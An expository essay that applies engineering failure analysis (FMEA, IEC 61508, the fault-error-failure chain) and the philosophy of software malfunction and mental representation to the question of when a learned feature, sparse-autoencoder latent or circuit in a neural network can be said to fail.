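# What it means for a learned feature or circuit to fail

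## What do engineers mean by failure, and what are features and circuits?

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a system can go wrong. The analyst lists the parts, writes down each way a part can fail, and traces how that failure would affect the assembly around it and the whole system. The US armed forces described the procedure in 1949, NASA's contractors used it on the Apollo programme, and carmakers adopted it in the 1970s. It suits brakes, radios and power supplies, which come with drawings of their parts.

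A neural network comes with no such drawing. It has obvious structural pieces, such as its individual units (neurons), but Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that these often do not correspond to any clear role. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by finding the mechanisms inside them, has therefore proposed other parts. Features are, roughly, the variables a network computes with. Circuits are groups of components that together produce one behaviour. An engineer would want to know how each of these parts can fail. A feature might be inactive when it should be active, or active when it should not be, or the rest of the network might misuse a feature that is working correctly. Whether any of this is failure in the engineer's sense depends on what the words mean in each field.

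### Function, failure and failure mode

Engineers judge failure against an item's function, which is what the item is meant to do. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. A valve that closes in 20 seconds has failed, but only because it misses that requirement.

The most useful definition of failure for what follows comes from IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electrical, electronic and programmable control systems. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the definition, which covers both "termination of the ability of a functional unit to provide a required function" and "operation of a functional unit in any way other than as required". Other definitions cover only the first. For example, Electropedia,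 the online vocabulary of the body that publishes IEC 61508, defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required" in its entry *failure* (2017). A control unit that left the factory with two wires crossed fails only in the second sense, because it never had the required ability.

A failure mode is the way an item fails, described at the item itself. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres a minute. Its failure modes are no output, too little output, too much output, and too much fluctuation. An analyst could derive all four from the requirement without opening the pump. Electropedia gives "does not open" as a failure mode for a valve and a timeout that expires too early as one for software, so the term is not limited to hardware. However, the classic manual for failure mode analysis, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for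 Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), excludes software.

Engineers distinguish the cause of a failure from its mode and its effect. The Reliability Analysis Center's guide to applying the Department of Defense's procedure uses the example of a transistor with a cracked die (the chip of silicon inside the package). The crack is the mechanism, or cause. The failure mode is an open circuit between collector and emitter, which can be measured at the terminals. The effect is what the open circuit does to the equipment. Analysts following the procedure describe the effect on the item, on the next assembly up, and on the whole system.

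### One relay, worked through

A relay is an electrically operated switch. Current through a coil creates a magnetic field that pulls a metal contact shut, and a spring pulls the contact open again when the current stops. Suppose a relay supplies power to the motor of an industrial press. Its function is to conduct while the coil has current and to stop conducting when the coil has none, so it has two failure modes: failing to conduct and failing to stop.

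| Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect at the relay | Effect on the motor | Effect on the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact does not open | Heavy current has welded the contact | Current flows with the coil off | Motor runs on after the stop button | Press can injure the operator |
| Contact does not close | Coil has burnt out, or residue covers the contact | No current flows with the coil on | Motor does not start | Press stands idle |

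*Identify the causes of relay failure*, a troubleshooting page from the relay maker TE Connectivity, covers the problem of residue on contact surfaces. Lists of relay failure modes sometimes put "coil burnout" next to "contact open", which mixes a cause with a mode. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that many data sources mix the two. The confusion arises partly because coil burnout is a failure mode when the item being analyzed is the coil rather than the whole relay.

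Each row of the table is for one failure, with everything else in the press working. The Department of Defense's procedure requires the analyst to treat each failure as the only one in the system, but also to consider a second failure in combination with the first if nobody would notice the first.

The two rows can differ greatly in severity, and which is worse depends on the application. Electronic Specifier's *Relays in safety-related control systems* classifies a relay's failure to close in a safety circuit as safe and its failure to open as unsafe. In the supply to a fire pump, however, the same relay's failure to close would be dangerous. The Reliability Analysis Center's guide ranks the failures of a burglar alarm on similar grounds, putting a lost alarm in the most severe category and a false alarm one category below.

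### Random and systematic failures, and the chain from fault to failure

IEC 61508 sorts failures by their origin. A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time and results from physical degradation, as when thousands of switching cycles wear out a contact. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to some cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedure or the documentation. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples include a valve installed the wrong way round and a gas detector left in its protective cover after commissioning. A systematic failure recurs whenever its triggering condition does, even if the part is replaced with an identical one fitted in the same way. The standard places all software failures in this class. A trained network is software too, so if a deterministic computation can fail at all, the network's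 failures would have to be systematic.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms for how a hidden defect in a computer system leads to a visible failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault can be dormant, producing no error until some input or condition activates it.

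In the press, the weld is the fault. It may form while the motor is running, when the contact should be shut anyway, so the relay still delivers the right service. When the operator presses the stop button, the coil loses its current but the contact stays shut, and that wrong state is the error. The error immediately reaches the relay's terminals as current that should have stopped, so the relay has failed. The relay's failure is then a fault within the press. Whether the press also fails depends on its construction. If a second relay is in series with the first and opens normally, the motor stops and the error goes no further. Avižienis and colleagues add that most systems contain some accidental redundancy, which can stop an error just as well as deliberate redundancy.

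Engineers do not all use these words in the same order. Lundteigen and Rausand, following the older international vocabulary, call the failure an event and the fault the item's state afterwards, and they reserve "error" for a deviation still within the permitted limits. The order used by Avižienis and colleagues is more convenient for networks because it allows for a defect that exists from the start but has no effect until the right input arrives.

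Their paper also separates a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, from its specification, which describes that intention. A system can comply with its specification and still fail because the specification left something out. They concede that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable", and that people sometimes recognise one only by its consequences.

### Activations, features and superposition

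A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long, called activations. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in d-dimensional space, and most of the field's ideas about features are geometric.

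Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suppose that a feature is a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. If v is a vector of length one in that direction and x is the activation vector, the strength of the feature is approximately the dot product of x and v, which measures how far x extends along v. Early work on image networks suggested a simpler mapping of one neuron to each feature, because some units seemed to encode red or a vertical edge, but this mapping did not hold in larger models.

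A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles. It has room for enormously more if the angles may miss 90 degrees by a little. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks exploit this, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are almost perpendicular. The price is interference. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on have strengths a₁, a₂, a₃ and directions v₁, v₂, v₃, then reading along v₁ gives

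a₁ + a₂(v₂·v₁) + a₃(v₃·v₁) + …

If two features overlap by 0.1, the second at strength 5 adds 0.5 to the reading of the first, even when the first is absent. A threshold of 1 would suppress that, but three such features at once would add 1.5 and exceed it. The arrangement works because any one piece of text involves few of the possible features, so they rarely add up to a large error.

Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a component inside the model, such as a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal component the *vehicle* and what it represents its *content*. An analysis of failure needs the stricter usage, in which a feature is the vehicle, a variable that the model carries in its activations. For example, the feature for French is the direction along which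 the model represents French, not the fact that a text is in French. This feature can take a high value on a text that contains no French.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can read the features off the activations directly, because they lie on top of one another and their directions are unknown. The usual tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, f₁(x) to fₘ(x), by multiplying x by a matrix of weights, adding an offset and replacing every negative result with zero. Each of these m units is a *latent*. The decoder holds one direction dᵢ for each latent and rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum:

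x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant vector. The list of directions is the dictionary, and m is usually many times the number of dimensions in x. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents and is weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher picks. Together they train the SAE to rebuild each activation vector from as few directions as possible. (The decoder directions have to keep a fixed length, or training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the directions.) The penalty also tends to make latents that should be active too weak.

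The TopK variant drops the penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher controls sparsity directly by choosing k. Whether a latent is active on some text therefore depends partly on the values of the other latents there. If k is 2 and the values are 3.1, 2.4, 2.3 and 0.2, the encoder keeps the first two and sets the third to zero, although it is only slightly smaller than the second.

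Both versions of the training reward the SAE for rebuilding vectors sparsely, without reference to meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that do this best are the ones the model uses. A latent is therefore at best a good estimate of a feature, and some latents may match no feature. A person or another language model then looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description, called a *label*, such as "French text".

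Suppose that a latent with this label is active on French recipes and on no other French text. The label is then too broad. The model may have a feature for French in general, which this SAE has divided among several latents, or a separate feature for French recipes. The latent's activity alone is not enough to tell which. Williams and colleagues discuss a related finding, "feature splitting", in which the experimenter's choices lead to coarser or finer sets of latents. Engineers rarely have to debate the boundaries of a component such as a relay. For networks, Williams and colleagues doubt that there must be one true way to divide them up, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention.

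### Transcoders, circuits and interventions

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model got from one state to the next. A transcoder approximates that step. It has the same sparse middle, but it takes the *input* of one of the model's layers and learns to predict that layer's *output*. That layer is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. (The other main components, the attention heads, move information between tokens.) A good transcoder can replace the layer. Its few active latents connect input directions to output directions through fixed weights, so a researcher can trace which latents in one layer feed which latents in later ones.

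A circuit is a subgraph of the network (a set of components and the connections between them) that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The components may be attention heads, neurons or latents. For a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a proposed circuit might contain a latent that is active on "France", an attention head that carries this information to the end of the prompt, and a latent there that makes "Paris" more likely. A proposed circuit is a hypothesis. Researchers test it by interfering with the model and observing the output, commonly in one of three ways.

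Ablation removes a component's contribution. For latent i of an SAE, the researcher subtracts fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activation vector and lets the model finish running. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the model was relying on something along that direction. Setting a component to zero can put the model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so researchers often substitute the component's average value.

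Patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", saves the output of the attention head, and inserts it at the same place in the run on France. If the answer switches from "Paris" to "Berlin", that is good evidence that this head carries the identity of the country. This evidence is more specific than what ablation gives, because damaging almost any part of the model could make "Paris" less likely.

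In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. Adding the France direction to an unrelated prompt might make the model repeatedly mention Paris and Normandy. This shows that the direction can change the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses that direction at ordinary strengths.

A feature seems to lack two things that the relay had. First, people had settled the relay's job in advance, and the circuit diagram of the press shows when the contact must be open or shut. Williams and colleagues do describe representations as having a function, which is to encode information about the outside world and so drive appropriate behaviour. But no designer assigned that function to any particular direction in a model, and where a requirement for it could come from is an open question. Second, the relay could stop doing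 its job, since a sound contact can weld. The weights of a trained model do not wear, so a feature that takes the wrong value on some text today would have taken the same value on that text on the day training ended.

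## Can a deterministic function fail?

A latent's weights stay fixed after training, so it is a fixed function of the text. If a latent labeled "French text" misses a French text message, it never could detect that message, so it cannot have lost the ability. Somebody may have wanted a different function, but this one gave the output it always gives for that message, so it is hard to see what could have failed.

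People have long made the same point about ordinary software. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) describes the theory that virtual gears need no lubrication, and that a bug found after years of use is a flaw in the original design rather than a result of wear. The blog Entropic Thoughts concludes that software is pure design, and that a design can contain errors but cannot fail.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, takes this idea furthest. He argues that a computer transforms inputs according to whatever rule its physical structure embodies. Suppose an AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on, becomes too sensitive and starts to behave as an OR gate, whose output is on when either input is. Dewhurst argues that the gate still computes correctly, because it follows the rule of its new structure. If a damaged gate computes correctly, an undamaged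 latent surely does too.

This argument does not show that a deterministic function cannot fail. A relay with a welded contact also behaves exactly as its new structure dictates, and it has still failed. Dewhurst accepts that the gate may be a malfunctioning component and denies only that it *miscomputes*. The argument does show that structure alone cannot supply a standard for the right output. This is true of relays as well as latents, and the relay's standard came from the circuit diagram.

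Unlike the relay, a latent does not change over time, so it cannot fail in the sense of losing an ability. But IEC 61508 also counts operation "in any way other than as required" as failure, and a part can operate that way without changing.

### The dispute over software

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) make the fullest case against software failure in *On malfunctioning software*. They distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* when it performs its function less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type. For example, a car's starter motor is dysfunctional if it has a few missing teeth and only usually starts the engine. An artefact *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. Their example is a camera that takes good pictures but overheats and may burn the user.

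A copy of an artefact is dysfunctional only if it performs worse than other copies of the same type. (Philosophers call the copies "tokens", a term unrelated to tokens of text.) A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of that type miss as often. Copies of a program all carry out the same instructions, so none can perform worse than the rest unless its hardware is at fault. Floridi and colleagues conclude that software cannot be dysfunctional. A single copy also cannot misfunction, which would mean producing a side effect that normal copies don't, because every copy produces the same side effects.

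They allow that a whole type of software can misfunction in a loose sense. Suppose every copy of a word processor restarts whenever the user types English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. If a comparable word processor does not do this, or one could exist that does not, the type misfunctions by comparison. They still doubt that this is a genuine malfunction, because it always reduces to an error in the design or specification.

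On this view, a "French text" latent also active on Italian menus could misfunction as a type, since another SAE might contain a latent without that side effect. A latent that misses French text messages is more like their example of a type of pen that writes badly on most paper. They would not call a pen of this type dysfunctional, because it writes as well as its type allows, but they would hesitate to say it functions properly.

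The argument depends largely on where the standard comes from. Floridi and colleagues imagine a program that should multiply x by y but adds them because of a programmer's mistake. They hold that a copy of this program should be judged against addition, which it performs perfectly. An engineer who needed a product would judge it against multiplication and record a failure. Their claim that the copy does not dysfunction therefore fits the part of the IEC definition about losing an ability, because no copy could ever multiply. Under the "other than as required" part, the program fails on almost every input. What they call a design error is very close to what IEC 61508 calls the cause of a systematic failure, so for FMEA much of the disagreement is about words.

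De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, instead attack the argument's assumptions that the engineer has complete control over the machine's behaviour through the software and that software is a self-contained unit. They answer that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and that creating and running it involves many people and other programs. Its performance can therefore vary, often in undesirable ways, without a hardware failure or a design error. In a short summary of the work, de Haas (2025), in *Can't software malfunction?*, adds that there is generally no single clear answer to what failed and why.

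This position relies mainly on "operation other than as required". It could also cover the loss of an ability, for example when an update to another program stops an unchanged one from working. But Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, are not fully persuaded. They discuss a 2008 patch for the online game EVE Online that deleted a Windows start-up file with the same name as one of the game's own files, leaving thousands of computers unable to start. On their reading, de Haas and Houkes blame the Windows engineers for allowing the deletion, which moves the design error to another team without removing it.

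For latents, the criticism of complete control is stronger than the criticism of self-containedness. Nobody wrote the latent, and nobody could have predicted its weights by reading the training code. The second criticism matters less to determinism because, if a latent's value depends on the surrounding software, one can include that software in the function, and the larger function is again fixed.

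Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, had earlier proposed a broader vocabulary, in which malfunction as philosophers of artefacts usually understand it is only one type of miscomputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* sets out their categories, which apply to latents fairly easily:

- A *mistake* is an inconsistency, such as requiring a latent to be active on all French text and inactive on all recipes.
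- A *failure*, in their narrower use of the word, is a mismatch with the specification, such as a latent that misses French text messages when it should detect them.
- A *slip* is an error in the program's code, such as using a variable before giving it a value.
- An *operational malfunction* comes from faulty hardware, such as a damaged memory chip.

Only operational malfunctions can involve the loss of an ability. In the other three, the system does not operate as the people who specify and design it require.

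The specification is less clear for a trained network. Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own, because its function emerges when a training program runs on data. They propose treating the data, the training program and the resulting model as one system, and counting errors in the data or the training program as design errors. This helps locate the cause of a bad latent but does not settle what the latent should have done.

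### How a fixed fault gets a probability

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probability has a place in the analysis of software failures, even though IEC 61508 classes them all as systematic. A program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, but if the inputs arrive at random, the failures also occur at random.

For a latent, the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is

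pfd = Σ p(x)·w(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs, here whole texts. The term p(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and w(x) is 1 if the latent's behaviour on x departs from the requirement and 0 if it does not. The latent and the requirement together determine w, which contains no randomness. The deployment determines p.

If p stays the same and each input is independent of the last, the failures form a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* defines one trial as a run of the software from an acceptable starting state until it finishes, and counts the trial as a success if the execution and its result meet the requirements. According to *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, software engineers have developed this approach for more than forty years, and it has been successful in assessing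 protection systems for British nuclear power plants.

In a hypothetical case, an operator requires a latent to be active on every French document and inactive on every English one. The latent runs with the same weights in a legal archive and a messaging service.

| Kind of document | Share on which the latent is wrong | Share of the archive | Share of the messaging service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal French | 0.5% | 78% | 10% |
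| French text messages | 20% | 2% | 60% |
| English | 0.1% | 20% | 30% |

In the archive, the pfd is 0.78 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%. In the messaging service it is 0.10 × 0.005 + 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.001 = 0.1208, or about 12%. The chance of at least one failure in n documents is 1 − (1 − pfd)ⁿ, which for ten documents gives 8% in the archive and 72% in the messaging service. The latent is identical in both places, and its probability of failure differs by a factor of 15. (The example assumes that documents of each kind are alike in the two deployments. An analyst would also calculate missing and spurious activations separately, since their effects differ.)

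Whether a latent's failures are independent depends on what counts as a trial. Successive messages in one conversation tend to share a language and a style, so a latent that misses one will probably miss the next. Whole conversations from different users are closer to independent. Whether two different latents fail together is a separate question.

Some safety engineers reject statistical failure rates for software altogether. Daniels and Tudor connect the demand for these rates to reliability engineers who use FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks failures by criticality, and who therefore want failure mechanisms for software too. They note that the standard IEC 61508-3 accepts the statistical techniques, while DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, does not. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their examples violate the conditions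 for a Bernoulli process, so the examples do not count against the method where those conditions hold.

A similar doubt appears in IEC 61508 itself. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes a note in the standard which states that systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified because the events leading to them are hard to predict. This is a serious practical objection, but it concerns how well we can know p, not whether a fixed function can have a failure probability. An operator can estimate p by sampling from a log of real traffic. The estimate will be poor for rare inputs, and it may be useless against an attacker who searches for texts on which the latent is wrong.

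The usual measure for hardware transfers less well to software. IEC 61508 uses the average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), which is the average probability that an item is *unable* to act when needed. For a relay that engineers test periodically, the probability is low just after a test and rises until the next one. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* shows that if software restarts between demands, its PFDavg is zero even though its pfd may be high, because the software is always available but sometimes gives the wrong result. PFDavg covers only one part of the IEC definition, loss of ability, while pfd also covers the other, operation other than as required.

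### What is actually random

Running a language model involves some randomness, and the most familiar source is sampling. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. The draw happens after the model has computed its activations for that step, so it cannot change them, but it does change the text the model processes next. Sampling is therefore part of the process that supplies inputs, and belongs in p.

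Buda and colleagues ask what miscomputation could mean for an image generator that returns several pictures for one prompt. Each picture starts from random noise, and we can treat that noise as another input. The prompt and the noise together then determine the value of a latent inside the generator.

Floating-point arithmetic can make the same text produce slightly different activations on two runs. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors may change the order depending on how many requests they process together. This rarely matters, but a latent very close to its threshold, or nearly tied for the last place in a TopK SAE, could be active on one run and inactive on the other. Strictly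 speaking, a program that varies in this way is not a fixed function of the text alone. Engineers can often remove the variation by enforcing one order of operations, though this makes the program slower.

Bit flips are the closest analogue to a relay failing. A cosmic ray can change a bit in a computer's memory, which Entropic Thoughts counts as a failure of the hardware rather than the software. If the bit belongs to a stored weight, that copy of the model computes a different function until someone reloads the weights. A latent can then lose an ability it had, and one copy can become worse than the others. Floridi and colleagues would still attribute this to the hardware, and an FMEA of the computer would already cover it.

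### Is input shift a kind of wear?

Suppose the legal archive begins to accept text messages as evidence, and over two years its mix of documents comes to match the messaging service's. The latent's probability of failure rises from 0.8% to 12%. Someone who saw only the failure records might conclude that a part was wearing out.

The resemblance is useful for some purposes. In both cases a part that used to perform acceptably no longer does, and an old test result becomes misleading. The Bernoulli model assumes a constant probability of failure on demand over the software's service life, so a single figure for the archive would be wrong by the end of the two years.

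However, wear creates a new fault in the part, whereas a shift in inputs activates a fault that was already there. Buda and colleagues describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the background, because many wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. They count this as an error of justification even when the classifier gives the right answer. Avižienis and colleagues would call the fault dormant while wolves appear in snow and active when one appears on grass.

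This difference affects what an engineer should do. An identical replacement fixes a worn relay but not a latent. Restoring the old mix of inputs would bring the latent's failure probability back down, whereas lighter use would not repair a relay's welded contact. Input shift can also make a latent *more* reliable, if difficult inputs become rarer. Repeating an old test on an unchanged latent gives the same result apart from rounding, so the operator has to monitor the inputs and test on new ones. If the operator retrains the latent, *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* would treat the result as a new item rather than a repaired one, so the old reliability record would no longer apply.

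A closer engineering comparison is using a part outside its rated conditions. Floridi and colleagues describe an anti-aircraft missile designed for slow aircraft, whose inability to hit a modern jet is irrelevant to whether it functions properly. By the same reasoning, a latent intended only for formal French has not failed when it misses a text message, because the operator has used it for the wrong job.

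But a missile has a specification that states its targets, and a latent usually has no specification. The texts used to train the SAE could substitute for one, although they show what the latent was exposed to rather than what anyone needs from it. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* suggests that when a specification does not cover the environment in which software is running, success means meeting the expectations of the function in that environment. By that standard, the latent in the changed archive does fail, provided that someone can justify expecting it to recognise French text messages.

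## What standard makes a feature's activation wrong?

The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, responds strongly to faces. People also often see faces in electrical outlets. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) considers what would follow if the region responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. (The case is hypothetical, since the study behind the example did find differences.) The region might be wrong about outlets, or it might be right about a wider category, "face or outlet". Recording more responses would not settle the question, because both descriptions fit every response. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the description can make any error count as correct.

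Latents have the same problem. If a latent labeled "French text" is also active on Italian menus, that activation may be an error, or the correct label may be "French text or Italian menu". If it is inactive on French text messages, that may also be an error, or the correct label may be "French text other than text messages". By adding enough alternatives and exceptions to the label, one can count any latent's activation as correct in every case.

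A useful standard has to rule out most of these descriptions on grounds other than how well they fit the activations. For a relay, the circuit diagram does this. Networks have no equivalent because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "No human wrote the blueprint".

### Information, use and the possibility of error

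An activation can carry information about a text in the same sense that smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is factive. A state carries the information that a text is French only if the text is French. If representing something required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

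Researchers usually measure information statistically, which avoids this difficulty but still supplies no standard. The mutual information between a property X and a latent Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose half of all texts are French, and a latent is active on 90% of the French texts and 10% of the others. Knowing whether the latent is active reduces the uncertainty about whether a text is French from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A latent with the reverse pattern, active on 10% of French texts and 90% of the others, also has 0.53 bits. The figure describes the whole collection of texts and does not mark any single activation as wrong.

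In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes in full. In short, they are:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property on some input.

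Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a test for each. For information, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. For use, the researcher removes the information and checks that the model does worse. For misrepresentation, the researcher patches activations from an input that has the property into a run on an input that lacks it, and checks whether the model tends to treat the second input as if it had the property.

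These tests can show that a latent matters to the model, but they do not solve the disjunction problem. Suppose patching the latent's activation from a French letter into an English one makes the model reply in French. This fits the hypothesis that the latent represents "French" and the hypothesis that it represents "French or Italian menu" equally well, because both predict that the latent is active on the French letter and inactive on the English one. The use test has a similar weakness. According to Williams and colleagues, Harding herself argued that iterative null space projection, an established method of erasing information, fails to separate the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding alternative.

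Yetman accepts conditions close to information and use but rejects misrepresentation as a requirement. Harding included it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything alone. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that is accurate only about the highways. The second map is still wrong about the other streets, so the argument shows that a driver's success is a poor measure of a map's accuracy, not that standards of accuracy are unnecessary.

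Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers speak of representation. At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. A face area that also responds to outlets then represents "face or outlet", and no error is possible. At Level 2, the state must be potentially usable, meaning that its information is relevant to some goal, is in a format the rest of the system could read, or both. If the goal is to identify other people, a response to an outlet is an error. Errors can also come from format, as when faces and outlets produce distinct patterns that a simple linear decoder still confuses. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state. A state then misrepresents if it causes a mistake by having an effect that would have suited another situation, as when a hand closes on empty air as though an object were there.

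Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, which suit different research projects, but Level 1 is too weak for failure analysis. Levels 2 and 3 allow for error once somebody has decided what the system is supposed to do, though they acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about that. Even Level 3 can leave open what a response represents. Biologists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and triggers the strike at prey, but they still debate whether it represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". A strike at a dot on a screen results from an error under the first interpretation but not the second.

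### The human label

The most obvious standard is the latent's label. The label is in plain words, so a tester can check a latent labelled "French text" by collecting French texts that the labeller never saw and counting how many activate it. People also rely on the label when they use the latent.

However, a label usually describes what a researcher saw a latent respond to, not what the latent is required to do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe their own labels as "very rough interpretations". An engineer replaces a relay that doesn't match its circuit diagram, but a researcher will often rewrite a label that doesn't match its latent, because the label may have been wrong from the start. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation of a network depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and aims. One competent researcher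 could therefore label a latent "French text" while another labels it "Romance languages", and they could disagree about whether its activation on an Italian menu is a misfire.

A label can become a requirement if someone depends on it. Suppose an operator builds a monitor that alerts a moderator whenever a latent labeled "threat of violence" is active. The operator now requires the latent to be active on threats, and the monitor fails when it misses one. The model hasn't necessarily failed, because it never depended on the label and may have processed the threat correctly by other means.

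### The effect that training selected

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is the heart's function. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known theories of this kind, in which a part's function is the effect for which selection preserved it. *What does it mean to represent?* (Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya, 2022) explains how such a theory applies to a frog's fly-detecting neuron. The neuron should indicate flies, because doing so helped earlier frogs to feed. If a researcher tricks the frog with black dots on a screen, the neuron misrepresents the dots as flies.

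Training resembles natural selection closely enough to make selected effects a serious candidate for the standard in networks. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower a loss, so a feature that helps predict text tends to persist for that reason. This standard does not depend on anyone's label for the feature, and it can sometimes solve the disjunction problem. Suppose that during training, the feature's activation on French texts lowered the loss while its activation on Italian menus slightly raised it. Detecting French would then be the selected effect, and responding to menus would be a side effect, like the heart's thumping. Researchers could investigate this by ablating the feature in copies of the model saved during training and measuring how the loss changes on each kind of text.

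But a feature's selection history often fits several descriptions of what it detects. If nearly every small dark moving thing near a frog was food, selection favoured detecting frog food and detecting small moving objects equally. The image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them is a harder case. Its training rewarded it for detecting snow, so a low score for a wolf standing on grass is what training selected, even though someone who wanted a wolf detector would call it an error.

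Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya object to selection history on different grounds. They argue that a frog's ancestry is not inside the frog, so it cannot affect what the frog's brain does now, and only an outside observer could use it to identify a mistake. They want the system itself to be able to discover its errors, as a person does when something that looks like salt doesn't taste salty. In their view, a feed-forward network cannot do this. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, they hold that it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it correctly detected wrinkles.

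This is a reasonable demand on a theory of what a mind represents, but failure analysis does not need it. A relay with a welded contact has failed, even though the relay cannot detect the weld and the circuit diagram that makes the weld a failure is outside the relay. Selection history is a weak standard for engineers because training may have rewarded something that nobody requires.

### Causal role and success at the task

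The philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping contributes to the circulation of blood. This definition suits interpretability research because ablation and patching measure what a component contributes without needing any record of training.

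A part's actual causal role includes everything it does, so if a feature makes the model reply in French to questions about Italian menus, that is part of its role too. To call this a malfunction, an analyst has to name a capacity that it disrupts, such as replying in the user's language. The analyst's choice of capacity sets the standard, and causal experiments show only whether the feature helps or hinders that capacity.

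Another standard starts with a capacity at which the system can succeed or fail, and counts an activation as wrong if it makes the system do worse at that task. Researchers can test this by comparing scores with and without the activation. But the answer depends heavily on how they describe the task. In an example from Baker and colleagues, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to navigate the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food and the rat could climb out.

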